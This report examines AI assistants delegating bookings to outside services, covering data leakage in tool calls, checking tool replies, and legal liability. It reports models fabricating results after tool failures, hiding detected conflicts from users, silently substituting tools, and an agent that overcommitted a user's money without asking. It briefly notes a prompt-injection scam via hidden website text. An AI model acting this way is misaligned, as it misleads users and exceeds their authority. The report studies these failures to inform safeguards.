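A booking agent usually needs a name, contact details and dates to reserve a room. Some hotels have to record a guest's passport, but they can do that at check-in. The assistant should have withheld the passport details unless this booking required them. The GDPR also requires controllers to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, whether or not article 28 applies.

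Models often send tools personal data that the tools don't need. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on 20 everyday tasks and found such data in 81% to 88% of tool calls. One call for a weather forecast included a clinic's street address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm", although the service needed only the city. Explicit privacy instructions with examples reduced the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

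That test was small and its models are old. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in 265 workplace scenarios, with strong instructions to protect privacy. The setting was a team sharing one AI system, so the results are only indirect evidence about outside services. When a single agent could see everything, of the items it should have left out, GPT-6 Astra used 19.3% in at least one of three runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 used 40.3%. When each person had a separate agent and the agents had to ask each other for information, the rates fell to 11.9% and 11.4%. However, Fable 5.1 then gathered only 67.5% of the facts it needed, down from 98.7%.

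In the single-agent setting, GPT-5.6 Sol used only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed. If a traveller asks for a step-free room because of a recent operation, for example, the booking agent needs to know about the room but not the operation.

Li and Xu's remedy is a program that sits between the assistant and the tool and deletes unnecessary details or makes them less specific, for example by replacing a clinic's address with its city. In live tests, the program cut their measure of privacy exposure by 81% to 92% without making any call invalid. On a harder set of scenarios, its standard detector found only about 43% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses.

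The program also relies partly on the tool's list of required inputs. The outside service writes that list, so a booking company that wanted more data could mark the passport number as required. It would be safer for the provider, when it vets a service, to decide which data that type of service may receive.

Data can also leak after it reaches the service, because one booking agent may serve many customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that most language models learn to deal with a single user and do not reliably track who may see what. The assistant can reduce this risk only by sending less data.

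### Checking the reply

A reply from an outside service is only a claim about what the service did. A booking agent that reports paying for a room may be wrong, or the company behind it may have a reason to hide a failure. Trustees have to keep their delegates under review, and an assistant that has handed over $640 should similarly check the service's work.

Models are fairly good at spotting a failure when the tool returns an error message. Kraishan (*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 2026) put faults into multi-step tasks, including travel booking, and ran six models through 1,920 trials. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong, so the 58.8% overstates how many wrong values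 they caught. Reasoning models noticed faults slightly less often than ordinary models from the same families.

Missing data causes similar trouble. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives the first 1,000 of 10,000 records from a service and presents them as "the records". An assistant could make the same mistake by naming the cheapest hotel in Chicago after reading one page of results. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four models 2,100 times with failing tools. When the tool returned incomplete or degraded data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% when it refused access. In one case, the agent read half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

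A model sometimes invents a result when a tool fails to return one. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable value. The model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, 45.3% of responses either presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for not having one. Adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced dishonest responses across all failure types from 14.1% to 0.87%. The researchers also examined nine agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and found that none specified what a model should do when a tool fails.

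Every provider should add a sentence like that, but it will not help a model catch a believable mistake. A model can detect that "[REDACTED]" is not a bank balance, but a wrong hotel price looks like a right one. A reminder to check each result did not improve detection in Kraishan's experiment. When Yang and colleagues told models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the share of wrong search results the models adopted fell only from 75.4% to 70.0%.

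Comparing the reply with a second source is more promising. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that watched the agent's work and used ordinary code to compare the figures in its final answer with what the tools had returned. Confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. Such a check can catch an invented figure, but it would miss a false payment confirmation, because the assistant's answer would match the booking agent's reply.

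To check the payment, the assistant has to ask the hotel. It could send the reservation number and ask whether the hotel has the booking, for which dates, and whether it has been paid. Some booking companies pay hotels only around the time of the stay, so a missing payment does not prove that anything is wrong, but the assistant could at least tell the user that the booking company still has the $640.

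### Five steps at 98% reliability

Suppose the hotel booking takes five steps. The assistant writes the instructions, and the booking agent finds a room, reserves it, pays the hotel and reports back. If each step works 98% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all five work is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904.

Almost one in ten five-step bookings goes wrong, although each step looks reliable by itself. With ten steps, the chance that every step succeeds drops to 82%. For a five-step booking to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time.

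Real failures are rarely independent. A single outage might stop both the reservation and the payment, which concentrates the failures in fewer bookings. If the five steps always failed together, 98% of bookings would succeed. If no two steps failed in the same booking, 5 × 2% = 10% of bookings would fail and 90% would succeed. The figure for independent steps is therefore close to the worst case, if each step works 98% of the time.

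That condition is hard to meet because a step that works well with correct input may fail badly with wrong input. Yang and colleagues had six models look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. The models were right more than 98% of the time when both tools worked, but only 20% to 26% of the time when both returned wrong results. Later steps also seldom repair an earlier mistake. When Zeng inserted a wrong name halfway through a chain of handovers between small models, the name was still there at the end of 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format.

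Checks between steps can make a booking much more reliable. If a check catches half the failures at each step and the assistant can correct them, each step effectively works 99% of the time and the whole booking succeeds 95% of the time. A provider has to run the same task many times to find out how reliable its steps are. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

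### What to tell the user

Under section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third), an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows the principal would want. For a hotel booking, those facts change as the work proceeds.

When the assistant asks for permission to use the booking company, it should also disclose what data the company will receive and any commission. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, want an agent to show the exact itinerary, final price, affected travellers and restrictions before it buys anything, and consider "shall I proceed?" too vague. The assistant should name the company because the user may have no other way to find out who was involved. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that users may know only their own assistant, while agents further along the chain may not know who the user is, and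 calls the result an "accountability vacuum".

During the work, the assistant needn't report every search, but it should tell the user about failures and substitutions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash silently replaced an unavailable tool and then drew a conclusion that the substitute's data could not support. In another case, the model told the user that a required tool was missing but carried on with the later steps. Telling the user was more honest, but the user still had no chance to decide whether to continue. If the approved booking company has no rooms, the assistant should ask the user before switching to another company.

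Afterwards, the assistant should report the price, the reservation number and anything it failed to do. It should also distinguish what it has checked from what the service has told it. For example, it might say that the hotel has confirmed the reservation but only the booking company has confirmed the payment. Current models seldom disclose such uncertainty. In Yang and colleagues' search and calculation tests, models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers where they adopted a wrong result. Some had evidently detected the problem, since two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their private reasoning in 88% to 96% of the calculations where they went on to give the wrong answer.

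A user who wants to dispute a booking also needs a record of it and somebody to complain to. Shi and DiFranzo looked for both in 46 research papers and 17 other public documents about AI agents, such as technical guides and governance frameworks.

| What the source described | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
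| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the result | 2 | 38 |
| A way to challenge an action and get it reviewed | 1 | 28 |

Only one source included a clear route of challenge, and it was a general paper on designing AI that people can contest, not a description of a working agent. These counts don't show that deployed assistants lack such controls. Researchers have little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper, companies may have procedures they don't publish, and one person did the main coding. But people choosing an assistant usually have only the public documents, which cover what agents can do in far more detail than how to correct a mistake.

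Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier that links the user's request and permission to the tool call and its result. A traveller could quote the identifier to the provider, which would have to say who reviews complaints and what remedies are available. A colleague on the same booking should be able to use it too, without access to the traveller's account.

The provider should keep the record until well after the trip, because some problems appear only when the guest arrives at the hotel, perhaps months after the booking. The provider can do this without keeping a copy of the passport.

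## Who bears the loss when an outside service fails

When the booking company in the hotel example became insolvent, the user lost $640 and had to pay $700 for a new room. Good records help the user prove this, but the user still has to find someone who owes them the money and is able to pay it.

### The $700 under different rules

The trip cost the user $1,750 ($410 + $640 + $700) instead of the planned $1,050, a loss of $700. If the card issuer refunds the full $640, the loss falls to $60, the difference in price between the two rooms.

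The table shows who bears the loss under different rules if the user paid the booking company by card, $700 was a reasonable price for a replacement, the provider is solvent and the booking company's creditors get nothing. It leaves out legal costs and the provider's $50 commission.

| Rule | User | Provider | Banks behind the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the insolvent booking company only | $700 | $0 | $0 |
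| Provider liable only for careless choice, and it chose carefully | $700 | $0 | $0 |
| Provider liable only for careless choice, and it was careless | $0 | $700 | $0 |
| Provider liable as for its own acts | $0 | $700 | $0 |
| Provider liable, with a valid cap of $120 | $580 | $120 | $0 |
| Full card refund, provider not liable | $60 | $0 | $640 |
| Full card refund, provider liable | $0 | $60 | $640 |

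The user has a valid claim against the booking company. But even if the company's creditors eventually received five cents on the dollar, the user would get only $35.

If the provider is liable only for a careless choice, as under the French and Swiss rules on authorised substitutes, the user must prove both that the provider skipped a check and that the check would have revealed the problem. A provider that never read the booking company's latest accounts could still owe nothing if those accounts looked healthy.

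The $120 cap is six months of a $20 subscription, as in Anthropic's terms. Without a card refund, the cap costs the user $580. With a refund, the provider owes only $60, which is below the cap, so the cap makes no difference.

The loss could also be larger than $700. A user who proved that a careful assistant would have booked the $560 room through a solvent company might claim $780, because that trip would have cost $970.

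### When the assistant's actions bind the user

A user who regrets a purchase usually can't cancel it on the grounds that software made it. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, explains why in its Model Law on Automated Contracting and the accompanying guide. It adopted the model law in July 2024, but the text has legal force only in countries that enact it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to make enactment easier for Commonwealth countries.

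Under article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed what the software did. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the software for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

It is unclear who "uses" a hosted assistant. The relevant factors in the guide include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits and who benefited. The user benefits by getting the room, but the provider deployed the assistant and controls most of its settings. The guide adds that a person may use a system on someone else's behalf, and that article 7 does not displace agency law. If the provider is the user's agent and the assistant is its tool, the booking could be the provider's action, and agency law would then bind the user to it. The booking company could therefore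 hold the user to the $640 purchase whether the user used the assistant directly or the provider used it as the user's agent.

The same rule applies to the company. If its AI booking agent reported that it had paid the hotel, the company could not disown that statement by blaming its software.

A user who is bound to a seller may not have to bear the final loss. The guide separates attribution from liability and does not affect any claim the user may have against a company that supplied the system. For example, a user can owe a hotel for a bad booking and recover the money from that company.

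Under article 8, which countries may choose not to adopt, the seller cannot rely on an action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The $640 room was within the budget, so article 8 would not help this user. If the assistant had booked a $6,400 suite, the user could easily show that the booking was unexpected, but a hotel that sells such suites would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

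A signed purchase mandate, like those in the AP2 payment protocol, could give a seller reason to know that the user did not expect a charge. A hotel that had checked a $700 limit could hardly claim it believed the guest expected to pay $6,400. However, article 8 of the Model Law applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a seller could write into its terms that customers accept whatever their software does, and an assistant might agree to those terms without telling anyone. Consumer law could still protect the user, because the Model Law does not override it.

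*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind that the New York Times reported. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

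Under article 8, Heyneman could probably show that he did not expect to buy a sponsorship. He would find it harder to show that the businessman should have realised this, since companies do buy sponsorships and nothing in Yao's account suggests that anyone told the businessman about a spending limit.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the faulty software belonged to the seller. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference between that price and the bereavement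 fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

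The airline also relied on its contract terms but never supplied a copy, so that defence failed for lack of proof. The case therefore doesn't settle whether a company can exclude liability for its AI by contract. It also has limited weight as a precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision.

Moffatt had no assistant, so the tribunal did not have to decide when an assistant's actions bind its user, or whether the assistant's provider is liable for an outside service's failures. If an assistant had read the chatbot's reply and bought the tickets for Moffatt, Air Canada would still have given a false answer, but it could have argued more convincingly that the buyer should have checked the linked page, which software can read in a second. If a judge had agreed, Moffatt would have had to claim against the assistant's provider instead.

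In the hotel example, *Moffatt* would support a claim against the booking company for any false statement its AI agent made about the payment, but that doesn't help much when the company has no money.

### Card refunds and unauthorised payments

US federal law lets credit card holders dispute a charge for services the seller did not deliver as agreed. They generally have 60 days from the statement, which may be too short for a trip booked months ahead, though card networks' own rules can allow longer. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card issuer share the seller's liability for purchases over £100 and up to £30,000. In the hotel example, a British user could therefore claim the extra $60 for the replacement room as well as a refund of the $640.

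The British rule depends on a link between the card issuer and the seller that broke the contract. If the provider charges the user's card and then pays the booking company itself, that link may disappear, and the user's dispute will be with the provider.

The way an assistant pays can matter as much to the user as the provider's liability. Suppose the booking company offers a $10 discount for paying by bank transfer, which, unlike paying by card, gives no right to a refund. If 2% of such bookings fail, as in the earlier example, the card protection on a $640 booking is worth 0.02 × $640 = $12.80. An assistant that compared only prices would take the discount and leave the user $2.80 worse off on average.

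When an issuer reverses a charge, the seller's bank usually has to return the money and try to recover it from the seller. These banks therefore monitor travel companies' finances and may hold back part of the companies' revenue. They can do this much more easily than a traveller booking one room.

Separate rules cover payments the customer never authorised. The assistant paid the $640 within the user's budget, so those rules probably don't apply, even though the user never approved the company. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) distinguishes authority to spend from authority to judge, but a bank may consider only the first.

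Who bears the loss is less clear when the assistant overspends. US rules on electronic transfers generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it a card or access code, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for purchases by AI murky. Proof is also a problem, because a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes.

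According to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), California is examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents use their accounts.

The European Union will replace its current payment services directive, PSD2, with new rules (PwC Legal, *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*, 2026). Under the agreement described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a payment that a fraudster starts or changes will count as unauthorised, and the payment firm will be liable for the full amount. The firm must also refund customers who approve a payment because a scammer pretended to be one of its employees, as long as the customers report the fraud to the police and the firm. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect that firms will have to comply from the first half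 of 2028.

None of this covers an honest company that runs out of money. It may not cover a scam aimed at the assistant either. If an assistant pays a fake hotel because of hidden text on a website, the assistant starts the payment, and nobody has impersonated the bank's staff. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, concludes that regulation does not yet adequately cover this kind of fraud.

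### Package travel and defective products

The EU's Package Travel Directive already makes the organiser of a package responsible for every travel service in it, whoever supplies them. A package combines at least two kinds of travel service for the same trip, such as a flight and a hotel. The organiser must also hold security in case it becomes insolvent. If the provider were the organiser of the work trip, it would have to remedy the missing room, and the user would not need to prove that the provider chose the booking company carelessly.

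The provider would deny being an organiser. An organiser combines travel services and sells them or offers them for sale, and the provider could say its assistant only bought them for the user. That argument is weaker if the provider runs the checkout and charges one total price. Separate bookings also generally form a package only if the traveller selects the services before agreeing to pay, and in the example the assistant bought the flight before anyone had chosen a room. The directive excludes business travel under a general agreement, so an employer's travel contract could take this trip outside it.

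The same assistant could therefore owe the user much more if it bought the flight and room in one shopping basket than if it bought them a few minutes apart. This gives providers that want to avoid the organiser's duties a reason to split the purchase into separate steps.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, does not cover the $700 because it excludes purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, damaged property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally, so a user whose defective assistant wiped their family photographs might have a claim.

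When an outside service causes the damage, the assistant's manufacturer may still be liable if it authorised or agreed to the connection. Making the connection technically possible is not enough. The manufacturer is therefore more likely to be liable for damage caused by an app it built into the assistant than for damage caused by a website the assistant happened to visit.

### Three proposals for delegated tasks

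*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes "liability firebreaks" in long chains of delegation. At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. In the hotel example, the provider would either guarantee the booking before sending the $640 or ask the user whether to go ahead.

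The proposal doesn't settle who bears the loss if the user says yes. If approval moved the risk to the user, the provider could avoid most losses by asking every time, since people approve most of the prompts they see. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people who lack meaningful control into a delegation chain merely to absorb liability. If the prompt labelled the booking "with our guarantee" or "at your own risk", the user would at least know what they were accepting.

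Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from Promise Theory, which models systems whose parts make their own decisions. He holds each party responsible for what it accepts, because it could have refused. An AI agent is therefore responsible for rejecting a false result from a tool, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. For a hosted assistant, the owner is presumably the provider. Someone who runs an open program on their own computer may be both owner and user.

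However, Burgess also gives the end user "the final responsibility for using the entire chain of service". He accepts that people may agree to terms "with only half a thought", but still treats the terms as transferring responsibility for safe use to them. Both sides in a dispute over the $700 could therefore cite him, but he doesn't say how to divide the loss. He also relies too much on the ability to refuse, since an assistant can refuse a false payment confirmation only if it can tell that it is false.

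Yao would decide such cases from the assistant's logs. A court would look for a goal set by the user, steps linking that goal to the harm, and permission for the harmful step. It would also check whether the assistant crossed a high-risk boundary, such as a large payment, without asking. In the hotel example, the user set the goal, the booking served it, and the price was within budget, but the assistant did not ask before trusting another company with $640. Yao would treat this as the assistant's choice of method and place fault first on the company that built or deployed the assistant without adequate controls. A user who had knowingly given the assistant broad authority to pay might share the fault.

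If the logs are missing, Yao would let the court draw conclusions against whoever controlled them. That is sensible because the provider usually keeps the evidence and is also the likely defendant. In California, AB 316 already prevents companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that it acted autonomously.

Logs are better evidence of an unauthorised purchase than of a bad choice of company. They may show that the assistant never asked for approval, though the user might well have given it if asked. They won't show that the booking company was close to insolvency unless the assistant looked into its finances.

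Yao's legal analogy has another weakness. It relies on a test that courts use when an outsider sues someone who hired a contractor, but in both the Davos and the hotel examples, the person who lost money had given the instructions. A contract or agency claim against the provider fits that situation better.

### Who can prevent, insure and pay for the loss

Legal economists often favour placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Gabison and Xian note that users may be unable to tell whether an AI agent has defects and, even if they can, may be unable to change how it works. The assistant's provider can vet a booking company once for all its users and have the assistant prefer hotels that take payment on arrival. A separate model developer can do little about a booking company's finances, but it could train the model to check bookings more carefully.

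Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding payments in escrow, where a third party holds the money until the customer accepts the work. If the $640 had stayed in escrow until the hotel confirmed payment from other funds, or until the guest checked in, the user would have got it back and lost only $60. The booking company would have to finance the stay in the meantime, so it might charge more.

The design needs some changes for consumers. The service posts a bond that it can lose, but a customer who disputes the result must post a matching one. A traveller who has just lost access to $640 could have to find more money before anyone will hear the complaint. The dispute period would also have to last until check-in.

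Burgess's approach suggests a simpler precaution, which is to accept more than one offer. The assistant could hold a second, refundable room until the hotel confirmed the first. This would cost little for one trip, but if every assistant did it, hotels would face so many cancellations that they would probably stop offering free cancellation.

Providers are also better able than users to insure the remaining risk. If 2% of bookings fail and each failure costs $700, full cover costs $14 per booking before administration and profit. If vetting cuts the failure rate to 0.5%, that falls to $3.50, which a provider could pay from its $50 commission without charging extra. A traveller can buy insurance against some suppliers' insolvency, but would have to know that the assistant was using a separate booking company and check that the policy covered it.

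The provider's average loss may be small, but many bookings can fail at once. If one company collapsed with 10,000 bookings outstanding, the provider would owe $7 million. The provider could limit that risk by spreading bookings across several companies or by buying insurance. Yao notes that insurers are starting to sell cover for AI liability and suggests lower premiums for providers whose assistants ask before risky actions and keep good logs. Such cover normally pays only when the provider is liable. If the law held providers liable only for careless choices, a careful provider's insurer would pay the user nothing.

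Gabison and Xian expect providers to resist liability because providers can't predict how people will use their products. They would let contracts allocate much of the liability once courts and legislators have clarified the default rules. Unpredictability is a serious problem for some losses. A traveller who arrives late because a room was missing might lose a contract worth $100,000, and the provider could not have priced that into a hotel booking. The cost of a replacement room is much easier to estimate. A provider could reasonably cap its liability for distant consequences, but that doesn't justify a $120 cap on the cost of replacing a $640 room.

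On these tests, the firebreak proposal is the most useful of the three if the provider accepts liability instead of passing the risk back to the user. Yao's proposal pushes providers to add controls, but it may leave the user with the loss when nobody was at fault. Burgess's proposal gives the owner good reason to check what the assistant accepts, but it leaves too much of the loss with a user who cannot inspect the booking company or easily insure against its failure.

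A liable provider must also have the money to pay. Yao accepts that the framework cannot compensate victims when the responsible party is insolvent, and thinks mandatory insurance or a compensation fund would suit that problem better. A promise to accept full liability is worth little from a start-up with no assets, and the user could end up with two insolvent companies to claim against. The security required of package organisers is a good model because it protects travellers even when the organiser becomes insolvent. A small provider that could not afford such security could still offer rooms that guests pay for at the hotel.

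## Draft rules for delegation and tests of whether assistants follow them

In the hotel example, it is unclear under existing law whether the provider is the user's agent, whether the assistant had to ask before bringing in the booking company, and whether the user can recover the $700. A US Senate bill and a set of European model rules would settle parts of this, and a provider could settle more by offering a better contract. There is much less evidence on whether today's assistants would comply.

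### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (discussion draft, June 2026) is largely about competition. Any online platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to give users' AI agents access on the same terms as the users themselves. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares this to older US rules that required telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched and attach other firms' equipment. In return for access, the agents would owe duties to their users, and the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

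Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026. The U.S. Senate's record lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was still pending when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

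Section 3(g)(1)(F) of the June draft would bar an assistant from transferring the user's authority to another company, or to an AI system that another company operates, without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization". The recipient would also have to be subject to the same duties as the assistant. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced bill covers most of the other duties but doesn't mention this one, so the provision may have been changed or removed after June.

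### The hotel booking under the June draft

Letting another company's agent choose a $640 room would trigger the delegation clause, though buying the $410 flight would not. The user never expressly authorised handing over that choice, so the assistant would have broken the rule by not asking.

California's agency statute lets a human agent delegate without asking if the act is mechanical or local custom allows it. The draft has no such exceptions. They are less necessary for an assistant, since using a currency converter, for example, doesn't transfer any authority. But under the draft, a provider could not defend the hotel handover by citing the custom of travel agents or an emergency.

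The draft doesn't define "specific". A setting that lets the assistant "use trusted partners" is express but hardly specific. Permission for one named company to book hotel rooms for up to $700 each until the end of the year is probably specific enough, so the clause seems to allow sensible standing permissions. The right to revoke offers limited protection, because a user who changes their mind after the booking company has the $640 still has to get the money back.

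A bigger weakness is that the draft doesn't define "authority". If the booking company buys rooms and resells them, it can argue that it is a supplier and that nobody delegated anything to it. Either way, another company chose the room and took the user's money. A provider could avoid the consent rule by restructuring its contracts so that all its partners were resellers. The rule would be harder to avoid if it applied whenever another company chooses for the user, whatever the contracts call that company.

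The requirement that the recipient owe the same duties resembles article 28 of the GDPR, which requires a data processor to bind any processor it hires to the same obligations. It is useful because the booking agent could not pass the job to a third company without asking the user again, so approving one company would not mean approving everyone it works with. But the draft doesn't say clearly how the booking company becomes subject to the duties. It might already be a registered provider of agents, or it might accept the duties in a contract with the assistant's provider. The contract would be a weaker safeguard, because the FTC would enforce the Act but not private agreements.

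The duties could not be waived or limited by a contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". The user could therefore authorise the handover but not release the booking company from its duty of care. A prompt offering the booking "at your own risk" would not change what either company owed. This is much stricter than the common law, under which Barclays avoided liability to Calico Printers because of a single clause.

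The duties apply only to a fairly narrow group of assistants. A "custodial user agent" is software that the user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform, so an assistant that only visited the websites of small hotels would not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser and act as if they were the user. It is written on the assumption that agents access a platform through a separate channel. A provider that wanted to avoid registration would have a reason to keep its agent working through the user's browser.

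### The $50 commission under the June draft

An assistant may not manage the user's purchases in a way that benefits itself "to the detriment of the user". This wording is odd because software can't receive a commission, but a court or the FTC would presumably treat a benefit to the provider as a benefit to the assistant.

The test is stricter than the common-law rule against unauthorised profits in some cases and more lenient in others. The table covers the case where the provider is a fiduciary at common law and its assistant falls under the Act.

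| What happened | Common-law rule | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Provider secretly took $50 and an equivalent room cost $80 less | Breach | Breach |
| Provider secretly took $50 on the cheapest room | Breach; the user can claim the $50 | Probably no breach |
| User gave informed consent to the $50 and to the dearer room | No breach | Possibly still a breach |

The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office supports the second row. It accepts that providers might earn money from affiliate links, as long as the agent has not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's. It also mentions user fees and contextual advertising, which doesn't rely on tracking people.

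The third row is less certain. If a user knows about the cheaper room and still asks for the more expensive one, perhaps because it is closer to the office, an assistant that follows that instruction has arguably caused no detriment. The ban on waivers would matter more where a user had clicked "agree" on a general statement about commissions, because that consent would have no effect.

The common-law rule has a major advantage for users, who can claim a secret commission without proving anything about prices. Under the draft, somebody would have to show that the user lost out, which in the hotel example means finding the $560 room. The draft requires real-time records of the actions an assistant takes, but it does not clearly require records of the offers the assistant saw and rejected, which would contain the evidence of detriment.

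### Who pays the $700

The June draft does not assign the loss to anyone or give users a right to sue. Users could complain to the FTC, which would treat a breach like a violation of its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, but the fine would not compensate the user for the lost hotel room.

Part of the difficulty is that the draft places the duties on the software. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts against it, but one bad booking is not a pattern. Another clause, which doesn't mention a pattern, seems to let the FTC remove a provider from its register because an agent has violated a duty, so the consequences of a single failure for the provider are unclear.

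The draft would also set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes. It lists harms to businesses and the government but not to individuals like the traveller who lost $700, which is strange for a bill that aims to protect consumers.

Davis Wright Tremaine reaches the same conclusion about the introduced bill. In its example, a user asks an AI agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not specify how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share such a loss, or when an AI agent can legally bind its user.

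State law would fill some of the gap, since the draft overrides it only where the two conflict. A user could still sue the provider under agency or contract law and might cite the federal duty of care as evidence of what the provider should have done. How much the user could recover might then depend on whether the $120 liability cap in the provider's terms is valid, which the draft does not settle. The user could argue that the cap "limits" a duty that nobody may limit, and the provider could answer that it limits only the compensation, not the duty.

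### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute is an independent non-profit that drafts proposals for legislators. Its rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them. Its members adopted the 25 articles on digital assistants on April 15, 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Christian Twigg-Flesner, one of the four lead drafters, admitted that the work involved "quite a bit of uncertainty about the current technological capabilities".

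Unlike the Senate bill, the rules start from the contract between a consumer and the supplier of a digital assistant, whose role corresponds to that of the provider in this report. They apply whether or not the assistant seeks access to a large platform. Marie Jull Sørensen, another of the lead drafters, explained the main provisions in the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*.

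Article 6 is meant to keep the consumer in control. The supplier must provide either a confirmation step or a chance to object, or let consumers opt out entirely. For the hotel booking, a confirmation step would mean that nothing happens until the user approves the $640 room. A chance to object would give little protection to a user who is asleep, as Heyneman was in the Davos dispute, because the booking goes ahead unless the user stops it.

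Confirming a purchase is also not quite the same as consenting to a transfer of authority. The American clause handles this better because it addresses the transfer itself, but the European rule is better when no transfer takes place, such as when the assistant itself chooses an unsuitable room.

Article 12 deals with conflicts of interest, and article 15 requires suppliers to warn users about problematic trading partners once they become aware of them. If the provider had known that other users had arrived at hotels the booking company had not paid, it would have had to warn the user before its assistant sent another $640. The duty is sensible, and the June draft has no direct equivalent, though its general ban on foreseeable harm might produce the same result. But article 15 doesn't itself require suppliers to look for problems, so a provider that kept no records of failed bookings would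 have nothing to warn about. The rule therefore works well only alongside a duty to check.

Article 22 limits when a digital assistant's actions count as the consumer's own. Like article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, it would probably help the consumer more with an unexpected $6,400 suite than with the $640 room.

### Duties that a provider accepts by contract

Greenwood's survey found that none of four leading providers accepted defined duties of loyalty or care. Greenwood has also drafted a model contract in which a provider voluntarily accepts such duties. The provider would agree in writing to act for the user, so nobody would have to infer its consent from its advertising.

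Unlike the Senate draft, a contract would also give the user a direct claim against the provider. An express promise of loyalty would be especially valuable in the UK after *Hopcraft*.

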